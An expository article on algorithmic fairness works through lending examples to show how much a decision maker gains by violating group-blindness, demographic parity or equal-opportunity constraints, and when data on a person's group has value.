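# How much a decision maker gains from unfair rules, and how data on groups predict that gain

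## Decision rules, groups and fairness constraints

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies make many of their decisions about people by rule. A bank sets conditions for a loan, an insurer looks up premiums in a table, and a court service scores defendants for their risk of reoffending. An organisation that chooses its rule purely for its own results will often approve men and women, or people of different races, at different rates or by different standards. Research on algorithmic fairness commonly treats this as constrained optimisation, in which the organisation maximises its utility and a fairness requirement limits the rules it may choose from. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) sets out an early version, using a university that selects people as the example. The gain from unfairness is, roughly, the extra utility the organisation would get without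 the requirement.

### A lender's rule

Suppose a lender approves or refuses loans of one fixed size. The lender is the decision maker, which means it chooses the rule and keeps the profit. The context, X, is what the lender knows about an applicant when it decides, such as income, debts and payment history. Each applicant belongs to a stratum, or group, S, made up of people who share a value of a protected attribute such as sex or race. X excludes that attribute so that one can examine separately what it adds. The outcome, Y, is what the lender cares about, with Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Y = 0 if not. The lender later learns Y only for the applicants it approves, which makes some fairness requirements hard to check.

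A policy, or rule, is a function that gives each applicant's probability of approval, based on whatever information the rule may use. Most policies in use return only yes or no. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017), a paper on pretrial detention, defines a decision rule more broadly as any function with values between 0 and 1, so a rule can also decide by lottery. We write π(x, s) for the probability of approval and D = 1 for an approval.

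The payoff is the lender's expected utility from approving a given person, with refusal counted as zero. Suppose that a repaid loan earns the lender 10 and a default costs it 40. An applicant who repays with probability p then has a payoff of 10p − 40(1 − p), or 50p − 40. At p = 0.9 that is a gain of 5, at p = 0.7 a loss of 5, and the two sides balance at 0.8. With a gain g and a loss l in place of the numbers, the payoff is positive exactly when

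p > l / (g + l).

The lender's total utility is the average, over all applicants, of π(x, s) times the payoff. The lender can decide on each applicant independently, so it does best to approve everyone whose payoff is positive and refuse everyone whose payoff is negative. This amounts to a single threshold on the probability of repayment. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, derive this threshold in equivalent terms. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, give a longer formula that also includes a cost for refusing a good borrower and a benefit for refusing a bad one. It reduces to l / (g + l) when that cost and benefit are both zero.

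The argument assumes that the lender's score is close to the true probability of repayment, a condition that *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, identifies as key. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) add three complications: the decision maker may be averse to risk, may lack the capital to fund every worthwhile loan, or may face decisions whose value depends on what happens to other applicants. Limited capital affects the argument least, because a lender with money for 1,000 loans makes the 1,000 with the highest payoffs, which only raises the cut-off. Dependence between applicants affects it more, because the lender's total payoff is no longer a sum of separate terms for each applicant.

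Group membership can affect the decision even when everybody faces the same cut-off, because the probability that the lender compares with the cut-off may depend on S. Suppose the lender uses its data to estimate a probability of 0.83 for a woman and 0.77 for a man with the same income, debts and history. If the cut-off lies between these values, she gets the loan and he does not.

### Dependence and conditional independence

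Two quantities are statistically dependent if learning one changes the probabilities of the other, and independent otherwise. They are conditionally independent given a third quantity if, once the third is known, learning one of them does not change the probabilities of the other.

Suppose that applicants with high incomes repay 95% of the time and applicants with low incomes 75% of the time, whichever group they belong to. In group A 80% have high incomes, in group B 40%. Overall, group A repays 91% of the time and group B 83%, so group and repayment are dependent. Yet a lender who already knows an applicant's income learns nothing about repayment from the group. In symbols,

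P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = s) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

where the bar stands for "given". The reverse can happen too: two groups may repay equally often overall while, at every level of income, one of them repays more often than the other.

In practice, outcomes often still depend on group among people with the same score. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. Adding the defendant's sex to the score could therefore improve the forecast.

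### Four constraints

Group-blindness bars the policy from taking S as an input. For every context x and any two groups a and b,

π(x, a) = π(x, b).

If a lending rule ignores sex, a man and a woman with the same income, debts and payment history have the same chance of a loan. Legal scholars call the principle of ignoring such attributes anti-classification. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call it "fairness through unawareness" and reject it as ineffective because other features can predict the omitted attribute.

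Demographic parity, which some authors call statistical parity, concerns results. Every group must receive approvals at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | S = a) = P(D = 1 | S = b).

Under demographic parity, a lender that approves 60% of the men who apply must also approve 60% of the women. Hardt and colleagues have two objections. First, a lender can comply by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Second, when groups repay at different rates, a lender with a perfect forecast can't approve exactly the applicants who would repay. For example, if 80 of 100 applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B would repay, approving those 130 people would violate the constraint.

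Their own proposals compare only people with the same outcome. Equal opportunity looks at the applicants who would repay:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, S = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, S = b).

If 70% of the men who would repay get a loan, so must 70% of the women who would repay. Equalised odds adds the same condition for the people who would default:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, S = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, S = b), for y = 1 and y = 0.

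Equalised odds also requires that if the lender approves 20% of the men who would default, it approves 20% of the women who would. The far-sighted lender satisfies both constraints, since it approves all the good borrowers in each group and none of the bad ones. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example of a rule that violates both. In loan terms, the rule approves 70% of the good borrowers and 20% of the bad ones in one group, and 40% of each in the other. Approving 70% of the good borrowers in the second group would satisfy equal opportunity but still violate equalised odds.

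These constraints all require the decision to be independent of the group, but under different conditions. Demographic parity requires independence unconditionally. Equalised odds requires it given the outcome, and equal opportunity requires it only among people who would repay. Group-blindness requires it given the context.

Group-blindness limits what a rule may take as input, while the other three constraints limit what its decisions must look like. An auditor who can read the rule can check group-blindness without seeing any applicant's file. To check the other three, the auditor needs records of who belonged to which group, and for two of them also records of who repaid. A rule can satisfy one kind of constraint and still violate the other. For example, a group-blind rule that uses postcodes may approve far more of one group than of another. Conversely, Corbett-Davies and colleagues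 proved that the best rule under demographic parity generally sets a separate cut-off for each group, which group-blindness forbids. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) restates this result and its counterpart for equal opportunity.

None of the four constraints determines a single rule. A lender who refuses everybody satisfies all of them. Choosing among the permitted rules requires another criterion, which in this literature is the decision maker's utility.

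### Discrimination in law and in economics

American law makes a distinction similar to the one between inputs and results. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a practice, though neutral on its face, has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, whatever the motive. The Supreme Court established the disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The case concerned a diploma requirement that, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel, sharply limited black employees' eligibility for promotion and had little to do with job performance. Disparate impact is a looser standard than demographic parity because it bars only unjustified differences. Federal regulators dropped disparate impact from their lending rules in 2026, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending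 pivot*.

Economists ask instead why the decision maker discriminates, and whether doing so is profitable. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker treated prejudice as a taste that people give up money to indulge. His encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic* measures prejudice by how much they will forfeit to avoid employing, working with or buying from members of a group. A prejudiced lender turns away applicants whose payoff is positive. With the figures above, each refusal of someone who repays with probability 0.9 costs the lender 5.

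Becker argued in *Discrimination, Economic* that if a minimum wage or an equal-pay law keeps a minority's wages from dropping, an employer loses nothing by hiring other people and will discriminate more. Even then, discriminating does not raise the employer's profit. Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* explains that an employer with no prejudice may still have customers who would rather not deal with black staff. The employer's payoff from a hire then differs by race, and discriminating may be profitable because of the customers' prejudice rather than the employer's.

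Statistical discrimination needs no dislike at all. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, trace it to Edmund Phelps's work of 1972 and to Kenneth Arrow's. In Phelps's model an employer sees a test score θ, which measures an applicant's skill q with some error, and knows the average skill μ of each group. The best estimate of skill is a weighted average of the two:

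E(q | θ) = wθ + (1 − w)μ, with w = σ² / (σ² + σₑ²).

Here σ² is the variance of skill within the group and σₑ² is the variance of the error, so the noisier the test, the closer the estimate is to the group's average. If w is one half, a score of 70 gives an estimate of 65 for an applicant from a group that averages 60, and 60 for an applicant from a group that averages 50. If the job is worth filling only at an estimate of 62 or above, the employer hires the first applicant and rejects the second, even though their scores are identical. This can also happen when the groups have equal averages. If the test is noisier for one group, the employer will rate that group's high scorers below equally high scorers from the other group, and its low scorers above equally low ones.

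In *The Theory of Discrimination*, Arrow (1971) assumes that the groups start out alike. As Fang and Moro present his account, employers expect fewer skilled workers in one group, so its members have less reason to invest in training, and fewer of them become skilled, as employers expected.

Statistical discrimination can raise a decision maker's profit, because group membership improves the estimate of the payoff. The employer in Phelps's model avoids some unprofitable hires and finds some profitable ones. Dislike of a group cannot raise profit, because it adds nothing to the estimate and only excludes worthwhile people. Statistical discrimination is profitable only when the beliefs behind it are true. *Race Discrimination*, a 2020 review in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, covers recent models of "invalid" statistical discrimination, in which those beliefs are false. An employer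 who acts on a false belief about a group can lose money much as a prejudiced one does.

### The meaning of "unfair"

Becker's measure leads to an awkward result, which Corbett-Davies and Goel draw out with the COMPAS scores. A court that ignores sex will detain some women who are less dangerous than men it releases. It could detain fewer people and keep the public just as safe. By forgoing that improvement, they argue, the court practises taste-based discrimination against women, and it does so by obeying group-blindness. (They follow Becker in counting losses from ignorance as well as from malice.)

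The same rule can be fair by one standard and discriminatory by another, so from here on "unfair" always means "violates a named constraint". For example, a lender's gain from unfairness under demographic parity is what it earns by violating demographic parity. Someone who thinks demographic parity is a poor ideal can accept that figure without agreeing that the lender did something wrong.

Whether a constraint is the right one is a separate moral and legal question. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) uses "discrimination" for objectionable or illegal distinctions and "differentiation" for neutral ones. He also warns that an organisation may sort people into new classes that do not correlate with any protected attribute. Most anti-discrimination statutes would not cover this, though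 it could still be unfair in the ordinary sense, for instance by reinforcing social inequality.

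## The gain from unfairness and the rule it is measured against

Under a fairness constraint, a decision maker that cares only about its own results will pick the permitted rule that earns the most. What it loses to the constraint is the difference between that rule and the best rule of any kind. Write V(π) for the decision maker's total expected utility under policy π. The gain from unfairness is then

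max V(π) over all policies − max V(π) over the policies that meet the constraint.

"All policies" includes the group-aware ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat the same difference as a loss from requiring fairness and call it the "cost of fairness."

Both terms are maxima, so the gain compares the best rule overall with the best fair rule, not a lender's current rule with a fairer one. Suppose a lender could earn 450 with the best rule and 300 with the best rule under demographic parity, but its current rule violates parity and earns only 280. The gain from unfairness is 150, yet switching to the best parity rule would raise the lender's profit by 20. *Fairness vs Performance* points out that a discrimination lawsuit may depend on whether the decision maker could have reached its goal with less inequality. This lender could have, since the best parity rule earns more than its current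 one.

### Why the gain cannot be negative

Let π₀ be the best policy that meets the constraint. It is also available in the unconstrained problem, so the unconstrained maximum is at least V(π₀), and the gain is at least zero.

Montaseri and Gohari (2024), in *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications*, apply the same reasoning to an institution that is penalized for selecting two groups at unequal rates. The institution can always avoid the penalty by adopting a rule that satisfies parity, so it does at least as well as it would with the best such rule.

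Tightening a constraint can only shrink the set of allowed rules, so the gain either rises or stays the same. The gain is at most the unconstrained utility under any or all of the four constraints introduced earlier, because refusing everybody satisfies all four and has zero utility.

The gain is zero when the best unconstrained rule already meets the constraint. Under parity, if nobody's payoff is exactly zero, this occurs only when the same share of each group has a positive payoff. The size of the payoffs may still differ greatly between the groups. If everyone in one group is worth 10 to the lender and everyone in the other is worth 1, the lender approves them all, and parity does not reduce its total payoff.

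The proof assumes that the decision maker knows the true distribution of contexts, groups and outcomes, maximises the utility it actually cares about, and finds the exact maximum. Montaseri and Gohari assume a known distribution and exact optimisation, and call this an idealisation. Real lenders estimate repayment from past loans, often maximise a proxy for profit, and use training methods that may stop short of the best rule. A constrained rule then sometimes earns more than an unconstrained one, so the measured gain is negative.

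The definition also holds the population fixed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their measure "immediate utility" because it leaves out the long-term effects of decisions. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that once loans change people's finances, a fairer rule can outperform one that looked better on the old data.

Under the idealised assumptions, the choice of software makes no difference to the gain. *Fairness vs Performance* proves that the decision maker's utility has an upper limit at every level of fairness, and that this limit depends only on the population, the utilities and the measure of fairness. To find the limit, an analyst needs to know how many people in each group have each probability of repayment, but doesn't need a good forecast for every individual. However, the theorem covers rules that are allowed to treat the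 groups separately, and a lender that has to ignore group membership may fall well short of the limit.

### A loan example

Suppose that 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B apply for a loan. The lender can tell strong applicants from weak ones and knows nothing else about them, except perhaps their group. In A 600 applicants are strong and in B 300; the rest are weak. Strong applicants repay with probability 0.9 and weak ones with probability 0.7, whichever group they belong to. A repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs it 4. The payoffs are

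strong: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5

weak: 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5.

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model a bank's payoff in the same way. They also assume that once the bank knows a borrower's score, knowing the borrower's group gives no further information about repayment. Their experiments with American credit scores include the same four-to-one ratio of loss to profit.

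With no constraint, the lender approves all 900 strong applicants and earns 450. It approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. This rule is group-blind because the lender considers only whether an applicant is strong. The best group-blind rule therefore also earns 450, so the gain from violating group-blindness is zero.

Demographic parity lowers the lender's earnings even if the lender may use group membership. At a common approval rate of 30%, it can approve all 300 strong applicants in B and 300 of the 600 in A, chosen by lottery, and earn 300. At 60%, it can approve every strong applicant plus 300 weak ones from B, and again earn 300. Every rate in between gives the same total, because each extra percentage point adds ten strong applicants from A, who earn the lender 5, and ten weak ones from B, who lose it 5. The lender earns less below 30%, where it turns away strong applicants in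 both groups, and above 60%, where it approves weak ones in both. The most it can earn under parity is therefore 300, and the gain is 150.

The tie comes from the numbers in the example. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, study a model with qualified and unqualified people and prove that the best parity rule either accepts too few from the better-qualified group or too many from the other. The choice depends only on the sizes of the groups and the two payoffs. Write g for a group's share of all applicants. The lender is indifferent when

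g(A) × payoff of strong + g(B) × payoff of weak = 0,

and here 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 is indeed zero. If A were the larger group, the lender would prefer to accept weak applicants from B.

The applicants have more reason to care, because at 30%, 300 strong applicants in A lose their loans and nobody in B gains one. At 60%, nobody loses a loan and 300 weak applicants in B get one, about 90 of whom will default. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoid both the ties and the lotteries by assuming that risk is spread smoothly, so that no sizeable block of people shares a score. This example doesn't meet that assumption, because it has only two kinds of applicant and everyone of the same kind has the same score.

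Now suppose the lender must be group-blind and also approve both groups at the same rate. If it approves strong applicants with probability p and weak ones with probability q, its approval rates are 0.6p + 0.4q in A and 0.3p + 0.7q in B. These are equal only if p = q, so the lender must give every applicant the same chance of approval. Approving all 2,000 would lose it 100, so the best rule left is to refuse everyone and earn nothing, which makes the gain from unfairness 450.

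Equal opportunity gives another figure. In A, 820 people would repay, and 540 of them are strong applicants. In B, 760 would repay, and 270 of them are strong. A lender that approves only strong applicants therefore approves 66% of the good borrowers in A and 36% in B. A group-aware lender can equalise these rates most cheaply by approving only about 324 of the strong applicants in A, which costs it 138. Baumann and colleagues note that most group fairness criteria are incompatible with one another, so a decision maker has to solve the constrained problem separately for each.

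| Rules the lender may choose from | What the best rule does | Utility | Gain from unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | Approves everyone who is strong | 450 | – |
| Group-blind | Approves everyone who is strong | 450 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity, group-aware | Refuses about 276 strong applicants in A | 312 | 138 |
| Demographic parity, group-aware | Refuses 300 strong applicants in A, or approves 300 weak ones in B | 300 | 150 |
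| Demographic parity and group-blind | Refuses everybody | 0 | 450 |

The gain from unfairness is smaller when it is measured against a fairness rule that the lender only has to meet partially. For example, if the lender may keep a gap of ten percentage points between the approval rates, the gain under parity falls from 150 to 100.

### How the baseline changes the gain

The separate gains do not sum to the combined gain. Group-blindness alone costs this lender nothing and parity alone costs it 150, but together they cost 450. A regulator who added the separate estimates would underestimate the combined cost by a factor of three.

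Even for one lender and one set of applicants, the cost of parity therefore depends on whether the lender may use group membership. Parity takes away a third of its profit if it may, and all of its profit if it already has to ignore group membership. The value of data on group likewise depends on whether parity is required, since the data are worth nothing to the unconstrained lender and 300 to the lender that has to equalise its approval rates. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, call the setting where the decision maker can use the group attribute "awareness" and the setting where it cannot "unawareness". They note that unawareness is common in practice, because the law may forbid using the attribute or the attribute may be missing when the decision is made.

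The order of these figures holds in general. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) compare a group-blind rule with the best group-aware rule that approves the same share of each group as the blind rule does. The group-aware rule is always at least as accurate, and the two tie only if they make the same decisions. This is because a decision maker who knows each person's group can rank the people within each group and approve the highest-ranked until that group's quota is filled.

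The fall to zero is not general. It happens because the lender knows only one thing about each applicant. A group-blind rule satisfies parity if

the sum over x of π(x) × [P(x | A) − P(x | B)] = 0.

With two kinds of applicant, the brackets are 0.3 for strong and −0.3 for weak, so the two chances of approval must be equal. With a third kind, there would be three chances but still only one equation, so the lender could satisfy it without making all three equal.

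Lipton and colleagues say that a group-blind learner needs features that carry information about group, and that without them it can reach parity only by a trivial rule such as accepting everyone or nobody. But if the features carried no information about group at all, every group-blind rule would satisfy parity automatically. In the loan example, strength carries some information about group, since two out of three strong applicants come from A. The lender lacks a further feature that would help it tell a strong applicant in A from a strong applicant in B. Divol and Gaucher show that when such features exist, the best group-blind prediction under parity relies on an estimate of the hidden group.

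Other constraints can produce the same collapse. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) has an example with equalised odds. Put in terms of loans, there are two equally large groups, half the people in each would repay, and the decision maker receives a report predicting whether each person would. If the reports are wrong 10% of the time for everybody, a decision maker who follows them makes mistakes in 10% of cases and satisfies equalised odds. If the reports are instead always right for one group and wrong 20% of the time for the other, following them still produces mistakes in 10% of cases overall but violates equalised odds. The only rules that then satisfy the constraint ignore the reports, and they are wrong half the time.

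The baseline matters here too, because the decision maker sees the report but not the group. If it knew the group, it could satisfy equalised odds by reversing 20% of its decisions in the group with perfect reports, and it would be wrong in 20% of cases instead of 50%. Nobody in either group benefits from these reversals, but they show how much of the loss comes from the ban on using group and how much from equalised odds.

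In a university admissions example from *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023), the fair rule also admits nobody, because the fairness constraint allows only random admission and the average applicant has negative value to the university. This holds whether the constraint is equalised odds or counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group.

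Gupta and colleagues find that, in real data, the gain from unfairness depends strongly on the fair rule it is measured against. They worked out what a lender could earn under different definitions of fairness, using the German credit dataset, a widely used set of loan records. A lender with a separate cut-off for each group can keep about 98% of its maximum utility if fairness means making the worse-off group as well off as possible, but less than 75% if it means completely equalising the groups' average welfare. A lender with one shared cut-off could not come close to equal welfare without a substantial loss. They conclude that choosing a constraint before looking at the attainable trade-offs can be misleading.

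Another approach is to fix the baseline and vary the payoffs. Morgan and Pass (2018), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, consider a decision maker, such as a judge, who sees a classifier's output and a person's group. They ask whether any utility function with values between 0 and 1 would let the decision maker gain more than a small amount ε by using the group. In the loan example, the lender could not gain this much, whatever a repaid loan earns and a default costs, because the repayment rate for strong applicants is the same in both groups, and so is the rate for weak applicants.

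Their main theorem, however, is that a classifier can't both remove the incentive to use group and come close to satisfying equalised odds, unless the groups have nearly the same rate of good outcomes or the available features perfectly separate good outcomes from bad ones. The label "strong", for example, leaves the lender no reason to look at group, but it applies to 66% of the good borrowers in A and only 36% of those in B.

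### Better information can raise or lower the gain

The gain also depends on how much the lender knows about each applicant. Van Rooyen proves that noisier data never help a decision maker, even one restricted to fair rules, because anyone with the clean data could add the noise and then use the same rule. The result holds for any constraint on how decisions relate to people's true characteristics, including demographic parity. Better information therefore cannot lower either of the two maxima in the definition of the gain.

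Their difference can rise or fall. Suppose the lender knew each applicant's group but couldn't tell strong applicants from weak ones. The average payoff is 0.1 in A and −0.2 in B, so it would approve all of A, refuse all of B and earn 100. Parity requires equal approval rates in both groups, and any rate above zero would lose money, so under parity the lender would refuse everyone and the gain would be 100. If it learned who was strong, the gain would rise to 150. If it could foresee exactly who would repay, it would approve 820 people in A and 760 in B and earn 1,580. To satisfy parity it would refuse 60 good borrowers in A and earn 1,520, so the gain would fall to 60.

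One response to a large gain from unfairness is to look for ways to collect better data, which *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* recommends over imposing demographic parity at the last step. In the paper's admissions example, a university with full knowledge of its applicants would satisfy parity without being forced to, but with poor data it can reach parity only by admitting applicants who are unqualified on average or rejecting qualified ones. The loan example supports this advice only in part, because perfect foresight shrinks the gain but the modest improvement from knowing nothing to knowing who is strong increases it.

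### Approval, payoff and covariance

Two standard identities are enough to derive where a rule's utility comes from. Let D be 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a refused one, and let U be the applicant's payoff. The lender's utility per applicant is the mean of D × U. By the definition of covariance,

E(DU) = E(D) × E(U) + Cov(D, U).

The product E(D) × E(U) is what the lender would earn by approving the same number of people at random. The covariance is what it gains or loses by choosing whom to approve instead, and it is positive when people with higher payoffs are more likely to get a loan.

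The lender must decide before it learns the outcome, so approval can be related to repayment only through the context and, if the rule is group-aware, the group. The expected payoff can therefore replace the profit the lender eventually makes. Montaseri and Gohari make the same substitution in their model and show that it leaves the utility unchanged.

In the loan example, the unconstrained lender approves 45% of all applicants, and the average payoff is −0.05. Approving 900 people at random would earn −0.0225 per applicant, or −45 in total. The lender earns 0.225 per applicant, so the covariance is 0.2475.

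The law of total covariance splits this figure by stratum:

Cov(D, U) = E[Cov(D, U | S)] + Cov(E[D | S], E[U | S]).

The within-stratum part, E[Cov(D, U | S)], averages the covariances inside A and inside B. The between-stratum part, Cov(E[D | S], E[U | S]), is the covariance between a stratum's approval rate and its average payoff. Demographic parity makes the approval rate the same in every stratum, so the between-stratum part is zero, because the covariance of any variable with a constant is zero.

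In A, the mean of D × U is 0.3, the approval rate is 0.6 and the average payoff is 0.1, so the covariance is 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.24. In B, the covariance is 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21. The within-stratum part is the average of the two, 0.225. For two strata of equal size, the between-stratum part is half the difference in approval rates times half the difference in average payoffs, or 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Over 2,000 applicants, the two parts come to 450 and 45.

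Comparing them with random choice makes these numbers easier to interpret. In *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, Yu and Elwert (2023) use covariances within groups to study how a treatment, such as a college degree, contributes to an income gap between groups. For cases where an outside decision maker assigns the treatment, they interpret the covariance between receiving it and benefiting from it as a measure of how well it reaches the people who benefit more, compared with random assignment at the same rate.

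The lender's utility can be built up in the same way:

- If it approved 900 of the 2,000 applicants at random, it would earn −45.
- If it approved 600 people at random from A and 300 at random from B, it would earn 600 × 0.1 − 300 × 0.2 = 0. The improvement of 45 is the between-stratum part.
- If it then picked the strong applicants in each group, it would earn 450. The improvement of 450 is the within-stratum part.

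The between-stratum part, 45, is thus the benefit of unequal approval rates to a lender that chooses blindly within each group. The gain from violating parity is 150 rather than 45, because parity removes this part and also changes the others.

| Rule | Random choice | Within strata | Between strata | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint: 60% of A, 30% of B | −45 | 450 | 45 | 450 |
| Parity at 30% | −30 | 330 | 0 | 300 |
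| Parity at 45% | −45 | 345 | 0 | 300 |
| Parity at 60% | −60 | 360 | 0 | 300 |

Parity at 45% makes the clearest comparison, because the lender approves as many people as before and the random-choice term stays the same. The lender makes 150 fewer loans in A and 150 more in B. If the people affected were average members of their groups, each switch would cost the lender 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and 150 switches would cost 45. But the lender has already approved the strong applicants in B and refused the weak ones in A, so each switch replaces a loan to a strong applicant in A, worth 0.5, with a loan to a weak applicant in B, worth −0.5. That costs 1 per switch, or 150 in total. The additional 105 is the fall in the within-stratum part in the table, from 450 to 345.

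The between-stratum part is not even a reliable guide to the size of the gain. If the strong applicants in A wanted much larger loans and were worth 5 each to the lender, with everything else as before, the between-stratum part would rise tenfold, to 450. The gain would still be 150, since the lender could keep all its valuable customers in A and satisfy parity by approving 300 weak applicants in B. If instead only the weak applicants in A were different, and would lose the lender 5 each, the average payoff in A would fall below that in B and the between-stratum part would be −225. The gain would again be 150, because the lender refuses those applicants with or without parity. Approval rates and average payoffs by group are enough to calculate the between-stratum part, but calculating the gain also requires the payoffs from the people who would get a different decision under parity.

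## When knowing a person's group is worth something

In the loan example of the previous section, an unconstrained lender gained nothing from knowing an applicant's group, because equally strong applicants repaid at the same rate in both groups. Sometimes, though, outcomes differ between similar people from different groups, as reoffending did among men and women with the same COMPAS score. A decision maker can then gain from knowing a person's group, but only if the difference is large enough and close enough to the cutoff to change some decisions.

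### The value of information

Ronald Howard introduced the value of information into decision analysis in 1966. The value of a piece of information is the most that a decision maker would pay to learn it before choosing. If the decision maker cares only about expected profit, that amount is the highest expected profit with the information minus the highest expected profit without it.

*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* has a formal version. Let M be the features that a policy may already use. A variable S has value of information relative to M if

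max E(U) over policies that use M and S > max E(U) over policies that use M alone.

If M is the context X and S is the protected attribute, the difference between the two sides is the value of group information, which is what the decision maker gains by violating group-blindness.

The words "relative to M" matter. In one of the paper's examples, a college wants to admit able students but sees only their school grades. Ability has the same distribution in both groups, but biased grading adds a fixed amount to every grade in one group and subtracts it in the other. If the college could observe ability directly, knowing a student's group would not help. With only grades, it can use group to correct for the bias.

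Suppose the bias raises one group's grades and lowers the other's by one standard deviation of ability, and the value of admitting a student equals the student's ability, measured in standard deviations from the average. A college that knows both grade and group can work out ability exactly and gains about 0.40 per applicant. A college that knows only the grade does best by admitting everyone with an above-average grade, and gains 0.24. Knowing the group therefore adds 0.16 per applicant, even though group alone doesn't predict ability.

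### Why conditional independence makes the value zero

Take all the applicants who share a context x. Write p(x, s) for the probability that an applicant from group s with this context repays, and u(x, s) for the payoff from approving that applicant. When a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4,

u(x, s) = 5p(x, s) − 4.

If outcome and group are independent given the context, p(x, s) is the same for every s, and so is u(x, s). The same decision is then best for every group at x. Since this holds for every x, at least one of the best group-aware rules doesn't use S. A group-blind lender can adopt that rule and earn just as much, so the value of group information is zero.

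The argument also holds when there are more than two outcomes or possible decisions. *FairBED* (Hedman, Alger and colleagues, 2026) proves it for any set of actions and any loss that depends on the action, the unknown quantity and the context. The paper is about how to collect data that give later users no reason to rely on a sensitive attribute.

The theorem requires that the loss not depend directly on the attribute. Becker's unprejudiced employer with prejudiced customers violates this condition, because two equally skilled workers from different groups bring in different profits. Knowing a worker's group is therefore valuable to that employer even if group does not predict skill. The theorem still applies if Y is the profit from the hire rather than the worker's skill, but then Y and group are no longer independent.

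Knowing a person's group can be worth something even when the group and the unknown quantity are independent in the population as a whole, as the biased grades show. Hedman and colleagues have a starker example, in which a high reading on a measurement indicates a high value of the unknown quantity in one group and a low value in the other. Someone who knows only the reading or only the group can't tell whether the quantity is above or below average, but someone who knows both can make a useful estimate. *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues, 2021) calls information of this kind synergistic and compares it to an encrypted message and its key.

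When the causes of the outcome are known, one can check whether S could have value by drawing a diagram, without any numbers. The diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect, and the decision depends only on the features in M. S can have value only if knowing M leaves open some path between S and utility. In the college example, group and ability both affect the grade, and ability affects utility. Once the college knows a person's grade, learning their group changes the probabilities of their ability, because both help explain the grade. If the college knows ability instead, group has no remaining connection to utility.

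An unblocked path shows that knowing S can have value, but the actual probabilities and utility function may still give it none. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* proves that knowing S is valuable under some probabilities and some utility function consistent with such a diagram.

### A second loan example

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, 500 strong and 500 weak. The lender earns and loses the same amounts as before, so its cut-off is again a repayment probability of 0.8. This time, the repayment rates differ between the groups for both strong and weak applicants.

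| Applicants | Probability of repayment | Payoff | Best group-aware rule | Best group-blind rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 strong in A | 0.90 | +0.5 | Approve | Approve |
| 500 weak in A | 0.84 | +0.2 | Approve | Refuse |
| 500 strong in B | 0.86 | +0.3 | Approve | Approve |
| 500 weak in B | 0.70 | −0.5 | Refuse | Refuse |

The group-aware lender earns 250 + 100 + 150 = 500. The group-blind lender has to treat all strong applicants alike and all weak applicants alike. On average, it would earn 0.4 from each strong applicant and lose 0.15 on each weak one. It therefore approves the 1,000 strong applicants, refuses the rest and earns 400, which makes group information worth 500 − 400 = 100.

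All of this comes from the weak applicants in A. Strong applicants also repay at different rates in the two groups, 0.90 and 0.86, but both rates are above the cut-off, so the lender approves them whether or not it knows their group. Group information therefore has value only if outcome and group are dependent given the context, but this dependence does not guarantee that it has value.

The exact requirement follows from a short calculation. At context x, let G(x) be the average of the positive payoffs, with everyone else counted as zero, and let L(x) be the average size of the negative payoffs, counted in the same way. A lender that knows each person's group approves only the profitable ones and earns G(x) per person. A lender that doesn't know must approve everyone at x, earning G(x) − L(x), or refuse everyone and earn nothing. It picks the better option, and so falls short by the smaller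 of G(x) and L(x):

value of group information = E[min(G(X), L(X))].

Among the weak applicants, G is 0.1 and L is 0.25, so the shortfall is 0.1 per person. Among the strong applicants, L is zero, and so is the shortfall. The average shortfall over all 2,000 applicants is 0.05, which gives a total of 100.

Group information is thus valuable only if, in some context, people from one group are worth approving and people from another are not. This depends on the payoffs as well as the repayment rates. If a default cost 2 instead of 4, the cut-off would fall to two thirds. All four kinds of applicant would then be worth approving, so knowing an applicant's group would not help the lender, even though the repayment rates had not changed.

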